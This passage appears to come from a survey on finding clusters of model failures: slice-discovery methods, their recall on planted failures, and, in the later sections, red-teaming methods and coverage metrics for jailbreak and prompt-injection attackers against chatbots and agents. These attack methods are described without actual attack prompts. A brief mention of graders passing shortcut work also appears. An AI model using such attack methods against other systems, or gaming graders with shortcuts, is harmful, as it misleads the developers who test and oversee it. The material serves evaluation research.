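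In a smaller study of conversations, Saban gave five models 363 tasks that varied in the skill required and the depth of the conversation, then clustered the tasks only by which models passed them. The largest cluster held 162 tasks, mostly from the longest conversations, and all five models failed them regardless of the skill involved. Clustering by topic embeddings would probably have scattered these tasks and missed the pattern, although a tester who had recorded depth could have found it with a simple table.

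The silhouette score in this study was 0.92, but a high score is easy to reach when each record contains only five passes or fails, because many tasks have identical records. The algorithm also cannot separate those tasks, so if long conversations caused some of the 162 failures and ambiguous instructions caused others, they would still form one cluster.

The main study also had a very large cluster, with 278 tasks, or 22% of the total. Saban split it in two, but the parts remained mixed. A language model had named each cluster from the five tasks nearest its centre. A second model checked an earlier version of the names and rated only 30% of the tasks it was shown from the divided cluster as fitting their label, compared with 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 54.7% overall.

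### Representing how specific a prompt is

Prompts on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. A model might answer general questions about a medicine safely but give unsafe advice about the dose for a particular child. An ordinary embedding may place these two kinds of question close together, and the safe answers will then lower the cluster's failure rate.

Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, address this by representing each prompt as a box, with a centre and a width in every dimension. The centre represents the subject, and a larger box means a more general prompt. The box for "writing an adventure story" should therefore lie inside the box for "writing a story". For any two prompts A and B, the method measures how far A lies inside B:

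containment of A in B = volume of the overlap ÷ volume of A

This value is 1 when A lies entirely inside B. Swapping A and B usually changes it, whereas the distance between two ordinary embeddings is the same in both directions.

The encoder's training set had about 203,000 examples, including prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten in progressively more general forms. The clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the two boxes that fit into a shared box with the least extra space. This produces a tree with individual prompts at the bottom and broad groups at the top.

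Bhuiya and colleagues built trees of 500 prompts for each of 17 older models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. More specific prompts should be deeper in the tree. On pairs of similar prompts, the box trees matched a language model's judgement of which was more specific 68.3% of the time. Trees built from ordinary embeddings matched it 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. People found the judgement difficult, and four annotators agreed with one another only 45.3% of the time, where chance was 33%. The box trees still matched the annotators' combined answers 66.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the trees built from ordinary embeddings.

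A cluster counted as a weakness if the model's average score on it was around the 25th percentile or lower. The box trees contained 7.7% more of these clusters on average, and 13.5% more on a measure that gives larger clusters more weight. On the second measure, the box trees' results ranged from 30% lower for StarChat to 63% higher for Llama 2 70B, and were lower for four of the 17 models. The count includes clusters inside other clusters, so a weak group of 20 prompts and a weak group of ten within it could count as two weaknesses. The extra clusters may therefore include few new weaknesses.

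### Finding where two models differ

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They used about 80 million words from sources including web pages, books and code. For each word, they joined an embedding of the word in its context to the probabilities the two models gave it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to represent each word with about 50 of 3,000 possible features.

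Each feature defines a slice of up to 50 words, those that activate it most strongly. Unlike ordinary clusters, these slices can overlap. The method keeps a slice if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically at least 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the slices and checked the names, and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded the poor ones.

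Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predicted the text almost equally well overall, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 9.86 and 9.80. Even so, comparisons between these two model families produced more distinct features than comparisons of size or training within a family. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better with some kinds of spacing and HTML. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the original, but did better in 17 of the 26 slices where the two differed, including one containing exclamation marks after emotional statements.

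Some of these differences also appeared in what the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig took 500 texts from each of the larger 13B models and compared how often the models used eight strings, such as tabs and commas. Six of the differences were statistically significant in the predicted direction, though only three would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests.

The results depend on the weight given to the probabilities, much as Saban's depend on α. Tjuatja and Neubig set the weight so that the probabilities made up 70% of the input's magnitude. When they tried 90%, about 60% of the features never activated. A high weight also often grouped words with similar probability gaps but unrelated meanings. At lower weights, which model did better varied more from word to word within a slice.

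Different random seeds also gave partly different features, so the researchers suggest combining several runs. Some features within a run were nearly identical: four of the five slices where OLMo 2 7B beat the 13B version contained references to original illustrations in HTML files. The number of slices is therefore a poor guide to how many ways two models differ. For a safety evaluation, the tester would also have to replace the word probabilities with a measure of harm, such as the fraction of each model's repeated responses to the same prompt that are unsafe.

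## Searching automatically for high-error slices

A slice discovery method uses recorded failures to guide its search for slices, whereas in ordinary clustering the tester groups the inputs before looking at the failures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that a slice's average error exceed the average for all inputs by a chosen margin, and that its members be similar enough for a person to interpret the slice.

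Without the requirement that slices be coherent, the task would be trivial. A list of all the failures has an error rate of 100%, but its members usually have nothing else in common. Every method in this section is a compromise between high error and coherence.

The search also needs examples from outside the training data, because models often fit that data almost perfectly and the few remaining errors reveal little about new inputs. Similarly, if a developer trained a chatbot on a public set of harmful prompts, its errors on that set reveal little about how it handles new ones.

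### Combinations of known properties

The simplest searches use properties that the tester has already recorded, such as topic, language and prompt format. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool called Slice Finder that measures each slice by its effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average error in the slice − average error outside it) ÷ √(variance in the slice + variance outside it)

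An effect size of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. In the first section's test of 2,000 prompts, the language slice had an unsafe rate of 48.8%, compared with 4% for the other prompts, which gives an effect size of about 1.18.

Slice Finder starts with every slice defined by a single property, such as "language = Yoruba". It reports those that exceed a chosen effect size and pass a significance test. It then adds a second property to each remaining slice, checks the combinations, and keeps adding properties until it has found as many slices as the tester requested. Because eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, Slice Finder sets a limited allowance for false alarms across the whole search. Each test uses some of this allowance, and each discovery adds to it.

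This procedure would find the failures in the four-cell example from the section on people and languages, where the failure rate was 10% for every attribute taken alone. Slice Finder would report nothing at the first level, go on to pairs, and reach the two cells that fail 20% of the time. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data on one property at a time. A tree would have difficulty finding these cells, because splitting on either attribute alone leaves the failure rate at 10% in both groups.

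Chung and colleagues planted errors by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. The search over combinations located these slices more accurately than the decision tree did, and both did much better than k-means clustering. On census and credit-card data, the k-means clusters had an average effect size of about zero, so grouping similar records did not isolate the errors.

Slice Finder does not search within a slice it has already reported. On the census data, where the model predicted whether people earned over $50,000, one reported slice was "married", which contained 14,065 of about 30,000 people. If most of the errors came from a small group of married people, the tester would not learn which group.

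Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this rule because it can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their algorithm, also called SliceLine, gives every slice a score and returns the highest-scoring ones, whether or not they overlap. If *r* is the slice's error rate divided by the overall rate, and *s* is the slice's share of the test set, then:

score = α(*r* − 1) − (1 − α)(1/*s* − 1)

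The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The weight α sets the balance between them. SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. With α at 0.95, the language slice scores 6.15.

Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as the default weight, but at that weight no slice can score above zero. A slice can contain at most all of the errors, so *r* is never larger than 1/*s*, and the penalty is always at least as large as the reward. The language slice appears only if the weight is above 0.82. Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments, and a tester should use a similar weight.

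SliceLine can search a huge number of combinations because adding a property to a slice never adds inputs or errors. From a slice's size and total error, it calculates the highest score any narrower version could reach. If that score is too low to make the list, it discards the slice and all its narrower versions. SliceLine therefore finds the exact highest-scoring slices among the combinations it set out to search. It handled 192 million advertising records, with up to six properties per slice, in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four properties.

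A safety test with a few thousand prompts is tiny by comparison, so speed usually matters less than which properties the tester recorded. In the first section's juggler problem, either tool would find the troublesome fraction at once, but only if the tester had a column for it.

SliceLine relies on a minimum slice size (32 inputs or 1% of the data, whichever is larger) and on people inspecting the results, rather than on a significance test. Repantis and colleagues treat the output of such searches as candidates to validate separately. The section on checking slices covers how SliceLine performed in their audits.

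### Error-aware clustering

When nobody has recorded the relevant property, a search can use embeddings instead. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) is the best-known such method. It first embeds images with a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to place an image close to text that describes it.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels, and a mix of predictions by the classifier. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which slice each image belongs to and updating the slices to match. It looks for the slices that make the data most probable, using this formula for each image:

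likelihood = sum over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(true label | slice) × P(prediction | slice)]^γ

The exponent γ controls the trade-off between coherence and error. When γ is zero, the method ignores labels and predictions and becomes ordinary clustering. As γ rises, it increasingly groups images with the same kind of error, even if they look less alike. Suppose an image's embedding fits slice A 20 times better than slice B, but its label and prediction together fit B nine times better. If the slices are the same size, the odds are 20 to 9 for A when γ = 1 and 81 to 20 for B when γ = 2.

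To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands. On photographs, the top-ranked phrase was correct for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of failure.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted slices in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the models were real classifiers and others were simulations. The failures came from examples of a kind rare in training, wrong labels, or spurious correlations like the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

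The best embedding depended on the type of failure. With real classifiers on photographs, CLIP and an image-only model did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points on average. An outside model was the better choice for rare examples and wrong labels, but the gap was much smaller for spurious correlations. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its internal representation can separate patients with drains from those without.

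Domino also did worse than a much simpler method on spurious correlations. This method sorts the images into a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predictions, and returns each cell as a slice. It works well here because the correlation determines what kind of mistake the classifier makes. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs will miss the condition in patients without drains, so many of those patients fall in the same cell. The equivalent first step in a safety test is to separate unsafe answers to harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones, which takes a few minutes.

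More recent results also suggest that clustering should take errors into account. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compared several methods on four image datasets with known failures. It scored each method by taking the slice that best matched each known failure group and counting how many of that slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. With standard classifiers, Domino averaged 44% to 75%, depending on the dataset, and k-means averaged 5% to 20%. However, Spotlight, which looks for dense regions with high error, reached only 0% to 25%, so using the errors does not guarantee a good result.

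Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100%, but it works only with classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use those concepts to choose a label. If the list of concepts omits the cause of a failure, the method may not find that failure.

### How many planted failures the methods find

Recall is the share of a model's failure groups that a search finds. Measuring it requires a complete list of those groups, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this by building models whose failures they knew. In their test, SpotCheck, models predict whether a simple synthetic image of coloured shapes contains a square. For each model, they chose one to three kinds of image and mislabelled every training example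 of those kinds. The models learned to fail on those images and were about 99% accurate on the rest.

Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with photographs. The models had to detect animals, and the planted failures affected groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The comparison included their own method, PlaneSpot, which compresses the model's internal representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result.

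| Method | Planted failures found in synthetic images | Planted failures found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because Plumb and colleagues used an easier standard for the photographs. In the synthetic test, a failure counted as found if slices with at least 80% purity covered at least 80% of it, but for the photographs both thresholds were 50%.

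All four methods found a smaller share of the failures when a model had more of them. In the synthetic test, much of this shortfall occurred because methods merged two or three separate failures into one slice. A tester who received such a slice might fix one cause and assume the problem was solved. Most of the methods also did worse on more specific failures, which cover fewer images. Both patterns also appeared in the photographs.

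In the synthetic test, all four methods were also less likely to find a failure that depended on position, such as whether the square was above the middle of the image. The embeddings may represent which objects are present better than where they are. Methods that use text embeddings could have similar trouble finding failures that depend on where a harmful request appears in a long conversation, although SpotCheck did not test this.

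These figures may overstate how well the methods work in real use. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's settings on models with known failures, which a tester would not have. Two settings for Spotlight gave nearly the same average result but differed in how well they found broad and narrow failures, so a single setting may not suit every failure in a model. The planted failures were also unusually sharp. In the synthetic test, models gave almost no correct answers within them. *GH-ESD* criticises existing tests for relying on artificial correlations and offers an alternative in which experts annotated naturally occurring failures of models that locate objects in images.

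The ranking of the methods also varied between tests. Spotlight came second on synthetic images and third on photographs, but was among the worst in Konforti and colleagues' comparison. A tester has little basis for choosing one method over another for a new model, so it may be better to run two or three.

A search can exaggerate how badly a model fails on the slices it finds. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is correct on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search might return only the other 10%, and the tester might conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. To get a fair estimate, the tester has to describe the slice in words and measure the failure rate on new examples that fit the description. The section on checking slices covers the separate problem of whether people can infer the right description from a slice.

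### Learning a slice from a few labels

Tests on language models are newer and narrower. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* adds a person to the search. Someone notices one error and suspects a wider pattern, and the algorithm then picks further examples for an annotator to check. After each answer, it updates a classifier that predicts which examples belong to the slice. Picking the examples with the least certain predictions worked best.

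The experiments used online comments from a toxicity dataset, represented by the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. People had already defined the slices, which included comments about women, comments about Christians, and comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree". On several slices, the method came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on all the labels while using 2% to 10% of them. Its best accuracy on the "disagree" slice was 85.8%, using 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

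A few hundred labels were enough for slices about identity, where the comments share obvious words. The "disagree" slice was harder, and a simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% on it. The same classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when the researchers replaced the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder.

Accuracy can overstate how well a classifier identifies comments in a small slice. If four in five comments lay outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Precision and recall for each slice would show performance more clearly.

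The experiment also did not test whether the method can discover an unknown failure, because the annotator's labels specified which slice to learn. The accuracy figure measures how well the algorithm recognised other members of that slice. The method is still useful to a tester who has found a few suspicious responses and wants to collect the rest without reading thousands.

### Proposing and testing failure descriptions

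Language models can also propose what a group of failures has in common and write new inputs to look for more. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a tree of new ones. At each step, a language model either writes a question on a subject the tree has not covered or makes a small change to an earlier question, such as swapping a name. It uses web search and a Python interpreter to write the question and check the correct answer. The tested model then answers the question, and a grader compares its answer with the correct one.

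To choose which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

score = failure rate of its follow-ups + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to it)

The first part is higher for questions whose follow-ups often cause failures, and the second is higher for questions the search has seldom tried. Suppose β is 1 and the parent has had 12 visits. A question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 1.10, and one with one failure in two scores 1.61. ProbeLLM would build on the second question, because two follow-ups are too few to judge it.

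When the search ends, a language model describes each error, and ProbeLLM embeds the description together with the question. This helps group failures by cause as well as by subject. HDBSCAN then clusters the failures. A language model describes each cluster after reading a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge that ProbeLLM has paired with similar questions the tested model got right. The pairs are meant to keep the cluster's description from claiming too much.

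Across 12 models and five benchmarks, the tested model got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong. The search targeted hard questions, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail in use. ProbeLLM also produced more failure clusters than the original benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, it found 19 clusters averaging 12.6 failures each, compared with four averaging 60.3 from the benchmarks.

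Most of ProbeLLM's clusters contained no failures from the benchmarks, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues take as evidence that ProbeLLM found new kinds of failure. Some of this separation could come from differences in writing style, since a language model wrote one set of questions and the embedding includes the question text. For the five models reported, HDBSCAN marked between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found as noise, so a large share of them did not fit any described pattern.

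*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) extended the approach to AI agents and added a direct test of each explanation. ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new version in a working computer environment. If the agent fails again, a language model explains what the agent did wrong, at what stage and under what condition, and what it should have done. ProbeAgent then creates "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change the setting. If an agent computed a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might have it query a database and save the result in another format.

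An error counts as recurring agent behaviour if it appears in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few siblings to judge. Among the other 94, 20 met the standard, 26 recurred less often, and 48 never recurred.

About half of the explanations with enough siblings had no support beyond the original failure, even though a language model had found each one plausible. Some may still be correct, because an agent that errs only occasionally could avoid the error in three new tasks, and a sibling may not reproduce the condition as intended. But the result is a good reason to distrust any list of failure descriptions that nobody has tested on new inputs.

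ProbeAgent collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software and sorted them into 565 groups, 536 of which received a description. The groups averaged 2.2 failures each, so many of the descriptions must be based on one or two cases. Only 27 groups contained failures from more than one combination.

The descriptions are more specific than a fixed list of failure types. In a smaller set of 961 failures, one broad category, "incomplete", contained 264 failures that ProbeAgent divided among 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action without carrying it out, while others had stopped before delivering a file, and these problems need different fixes. However, the number of groups depends heavily on the method's rules. When the researchers removed the requirement that a group's members be more similar to one another than to outsiders, 505 groups merged into 23, one of which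 contained 650 failures.

Two people checked the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. This suggests that the descriptions usually fit, but the check was small and did not establish what caused the failures.

None of these three studies measures recall against a known set of failure groups. *Active Slice Discovery* had known slices, but its annotator's labels guided the algorithm towards them. Neither ProbeLLM nor ProbeAgent was tested on a model with planted failures, so their results give no estimate of what they missed. Researchers could build a test like SpotCheck for language models by training a model to fail on several chosen kinds of prompt and counting how many the search recovers.

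### What the searches cannot find

A search through existing results cannot find a failure that no test input triggers. ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent partly avoid this limit by writing new inputs, but what they find still depends on where they start. ProbeAgent started from 14 tasks that the tested agent had already failed. ProbeLLM uses only questions with answers it can verify, which rules out many safety questions, such as whether a reply to someone in distress was harmful.

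The search also relies on the grader to identify errors, so it would have missed the copied code in the last section's Commit0 example, which the benchmark passed. Such grading faults can be common. During 1,451 attempts to build a test for ProbeAgent, a reviewing agent reported 565 cases in which a shortcut would have earned a pass without the intended work.

Very rare failures are hard to find even when the data contains them. In a test of 2,000 prompts, SliceLine's minimum slice size is 32 prompts, so a failure group of ten can appear only in a slice diluted by at least 22 other prompts. Lowering the minimum would allow SliceLine to return the group as its own slice, but also many more slices that have high error by chance. Embedding methods have a similar difficulty, because a handful of inputs may not form their own cluster.

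Finally, a method can find a slice only if the failures share a property it can represent. A table search can use only the recorded columns, an embedding search only what the encoder captures, and a language model only patterns it can recognise and describe. Failures that depend on an obscure feature of the text, or that occur almost at random, will not form a coherent slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give developers a false sense of security when the search misses some of a model's failures.

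As with unclustered inputs, the tester should count the failures outside every reported slice and read a sample of them before deciding that the search has found the main problems.

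## Slicing when testers write new attacks

Most of the methods so far divide existing inputs. In red teaming, people or models write new inputs to make the target model fail, so the slicing axis also affects which inputs get written. A tester who asks for attacks on ten harm topics will get attacks on those topics, but they may all present the request in the same way. Regrouping the results by another axis, which can help with a fixed test, won't show how the model responds to attacks that nobody wrote.

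Suppose two teams each make 200 attempts against a model. One succeeds 100 times, always with a variation on the same attack. The other succeeds 20 times, twice with each of ten kinds of attack. The first team has a success rate of 50% and the second 10%, but the second has ten times the coverage, which is the number of distinct kinds of failure found. A developer who fixed the first team's one problem would learn nothing more from its other 99 successes.

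The second team's results are also less certain. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, nine or ten of the team's 20 successes are probably false alarms, compared with about five of the first team's 100. The second team has only two successes of each kind, so for some of the ten kinds both may be false alarms. The team should repeat those attacks before reporting them.

Automated attackers face the same trade-off. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests AI agents with prompt injection. One component looks for new weaknesses and another follows up promising ones. The follow-up component alone succeeded in 45.5% of attacks and found 24 vulnerabilities, while the exploring component alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Together they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. These counts treat every combination of harmful result, injection method and location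 as a separate vulnerability, so one underlying flaw may be counted several times.

### Human testers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversations on topics they chose themselves. The workers wrote 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template.

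Ganguli and colleagues embedded the conversations, mapped them in two dimensions and labelled the clusters by hand. They found expected clusters, such as offensive language, but also small ones about animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Reviewers also tagged 1,000 of the attacks using a list of 20 topics. They often chose "Other", so the list had missed a good deal. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) applied an automatic clustering method to the full dataset, which produced 38 topics and left 29% of the conversations unclustered.

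Clustering could not reveal kinds of attack that the workers had never tried. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code, although the models' training data included some code. In their own informal tests, they also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset. The workers' backgrounds may have contributed to these gaps. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether background affected the attacks.

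*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) controlled the assignments much more closely. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model, and a program randomly filled in the instructions for each one. The instructions specified which safety rule to try to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The testers still chose the topic.

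This design spread the attacks fairly evenly over the groups, which allowed comparisons between combinations of race and gender. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model broke a rule, but some combinations did. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. However, most of the raters belonged to the group that the attack targeted, so differences between raters could explain part of this result.

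Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether a tester's background matters. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group, expecting them to know the relevant stereotypes better, but found no significant difference in success. Background had a clearer effect on rating. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

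### Filling a grid automatically

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write attacks for every cell of a grid that crosses ten risk categories with ten attack styles, or ways of presenting a request. Each cell keeps the prompt that has drawn the most unsafe response so far. The search targets cells with weak current prompts more often, which keeps it from concentrating on the easiest kind of attack.

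After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues call this an attack success rate, but it is closer to a measure of coverage. It is the share of cells that ended with a working prompt, and it leaves out failed attempts made during the rounds.

The grid has two limits. Someone has to choose the categories in advance, and if a cell keeps only one prompt, testers cannot tell whether it contains one weakness or 50. *RainbowPlus* (2025) addresses the second limit by keeping every prompt that meets a quality threshold. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) keeps the two original axes and takes its risk categories from the classifier Llama Guard 3. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and encoding,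 so that developers can sort attacks by how they work.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by similarities in their text as the search proceeds, instead of using a grid. This can produce groups that nobody planned, but as with any clustering, they may not match the model's failures.

*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the grid to agents and counts an attack as fully successful only if the agent completes the harmful task with its tools. It compares its method with a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming, giving each 300 attempts against GPT-5 mini in each of five software environments. On average, T-MAP found fully successful attacks for 57.8% of the grid's 64 cells, compared with 32.5% for the Rainbow-style search. The agent refused only 23.1% of the Rainbow-style search's final prompts, so many of the search's attacks avoided refusal but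 then failed or stopped partway. Counting only refusals would have greatly overstated that search's success.

T-MAP's attacks filled 57.8% of the cells, or about 37, but on average they produced only about 22 distinct sequences of actions, so prompts from different cells often led the agent to do the same thing. The paper cautions that the share of cells filled is not a definitive measure of diversity.

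### What each coverage measure misses

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of categories with at least one successful attack. A category with one success counts the same as a category with 100, so a single grading error can add a category to the total.

Entropy measures how evenly the successes are spread. If *p* is a category's share of the successes and *K* is the number of categories on the list, then:

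normalised entropy = −(sum over categories of *p* ln *p*) ÷ ln *K*

Normalized entropy is 1 when every category has the same number of successes and 0 when one category has them all. He and colleagues also use the Gini-Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. This is the chance that two random draws from the successes fall in different categories. The index depends mostly on the largest categories, so it is less sensitive than entropy to rare ones.

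The table applies these measures to the two teams from the start of this section, and to a third team that has 91 successes of one kind and one of each of the other nine:

| Team's successes | Categories hit | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of one kind | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of each of ten kinds | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 91 of one kind, one of each other kind | 10 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

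The second and third teams hit the same number of categories, but the third team's successes are nearly all alike. Entropy reflects this difference, but it also depends on how many categories are on the list. If the list had 40 categories instead of ten, the second team's entropy would fall from 1 to 0.62 without any change in its attacks.

Results can also differ by axis. He and colleagues compared several models as the attacker in their system. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used almost as wide a mix of injection methods as the larger Gemini 3.7 Flash (entropy of 0.77 versus 0.78), but its attacks achieved a much narrower range of harms (0.59 versus 0.90).

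Neither measure distinguishes intended concentrations from accidental ones. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-teaming projects into the same 20 clusters. Their published counts give a normalised entropy of about 0.76 for STAR, 0.79 for Ganguli and colleagues' dataset and 0.85 for one from the DEF CON hacking conference. STAR's attacks were the least evenly spread, with more than half in three clusters about gender bias, racism and medicine. But STAR's testers had been instructed to cover those subjects, whereas the concentrations in the other two datasets were mostly accidental.

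To calculate average embedding distance, the tester embeds the successful attacks and averages the distances between all pairs. This measure needs no list of categories, so it can pick up variety that a taxonomy omits, but it also responds to differences in wording or length that have nothing to do with why an attack works. The average can be high even when there are only two kinds of attack, if the encoder places them far apart.

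In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that two measures of diversity gave opposite results. They gave an attacker model combinations of harmful requests and tactics from a large public collection. In 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 876 times and used 864 different requests. Combinations selected with a strong preference for whatever had worked before succeeded 4,500 times and used 1,052 different requests. The selected combinations were therefore more diverse by number of requests, but less diverse by average similarity between attacks, which was 0.35 compared with 0.26 for random combinations.

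The number of different requests rose only because successes rose so much. The random method used about 99 different requests per 100 successes, compared with about 23 for the other method. A milder version succeeded 1,552 times with almost no increase in average similarity, so a higher success rate doesn't have to reduce variety. Comparing equal numbers of successes from each method makes the difference in variety easier to see.

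### Scoring an attacker on its own taxonomy

An attacker that works through a taxonomy is likely to score well on that taxonomy, even if its attacks are no more varied in other respects. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had this problem in *AUTOPI*, where they measured their prompt-injection attacker's coverage with the same taxonomy it works through. The taxonomy, which they had published earlier, groups ways of writing hidden instructions into 34 techniques, and the attacker tries all 132 of its entries.

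AutoPI was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Its successes covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while PIMiner, the rival with the next-highest coverage, covered 22. Another rival, Climbing the Hill, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI but covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes shared one technique.

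To make the comparison fairer, a language model labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone, with the attacker's identity hidden. Labelling from the text mattered because only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's first pass through the taxonomy contained the specific entry it had requested. Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the requested style, so its grid may also contain mislabelled prompts.

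Blind labelling does not remove the circularity, because the labels still come from the list of techniques that guided AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis therefore added two checks. In the first, they compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5, so much of the original lead must have come from techniques that rarely worked.

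The other check used no taxonomy and instead measured the average embedding distance between attacks. They first replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder so that only its construction would count. AutoPI scored slightly higher than PIMiner with one encoder (0.47 against 0.45), but PIMiner scored higher with a second (0.53 against at most 0.50). On the scenarios that a standard fixed attack had failed to break, AutoPI led on both techniques and embedding distance, with either encoder.

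The order reversed on IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, where eight successes from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and eight from AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner's attacks combined about five techniques each and AutoPI's fewer than two, so a few of PIMiner's attacks could cover much of the list. On AgentDojo, the labelling may have slightly disadvantaged AutoPI's rivals, because a safety filter blocked some labelling requests. This removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, but almost none of AutoPI's.

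There is good evidence that AutoPI's attacks are more varied on the harder AgentDojo scenarios. Across all scenarios, its advantage over PIMiner is small and depends on the measure. Scoring all the attackers on a taxonomy that none of them had used would be a stronger test.

### Attackers that become less varied with training

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in three training runs. Each run rewarded a Qwen2.5 14B attacker for every successful attack on a Phi-4-mini defender and trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked.

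At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Between the start and end of training, attacks on the same request became more similar, with their average embedding distance falling from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed this and seen steady improvement, because the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. These success rates are against the original defender, so they don't depend on how well the defender learned to refuse.

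In two of the three runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing that variety had dropped, which could exaggerate the result. All three runs used the same 26 requests, so they are weaker evidence than three runs on different requests would be.

Attack length explains some of the drop. The attacks grew longer during training, and even before training, longer attacks tended to have smaller embedding distances. At the last checkpoint, the attackers retained 60% to 64% of their original variety, or 67% to 72% when Tava compared attacks of similar length. The experiment had no comparison group, such as an attacker trained against a fixed defender, so it cannot show which part of the training caused the drop.

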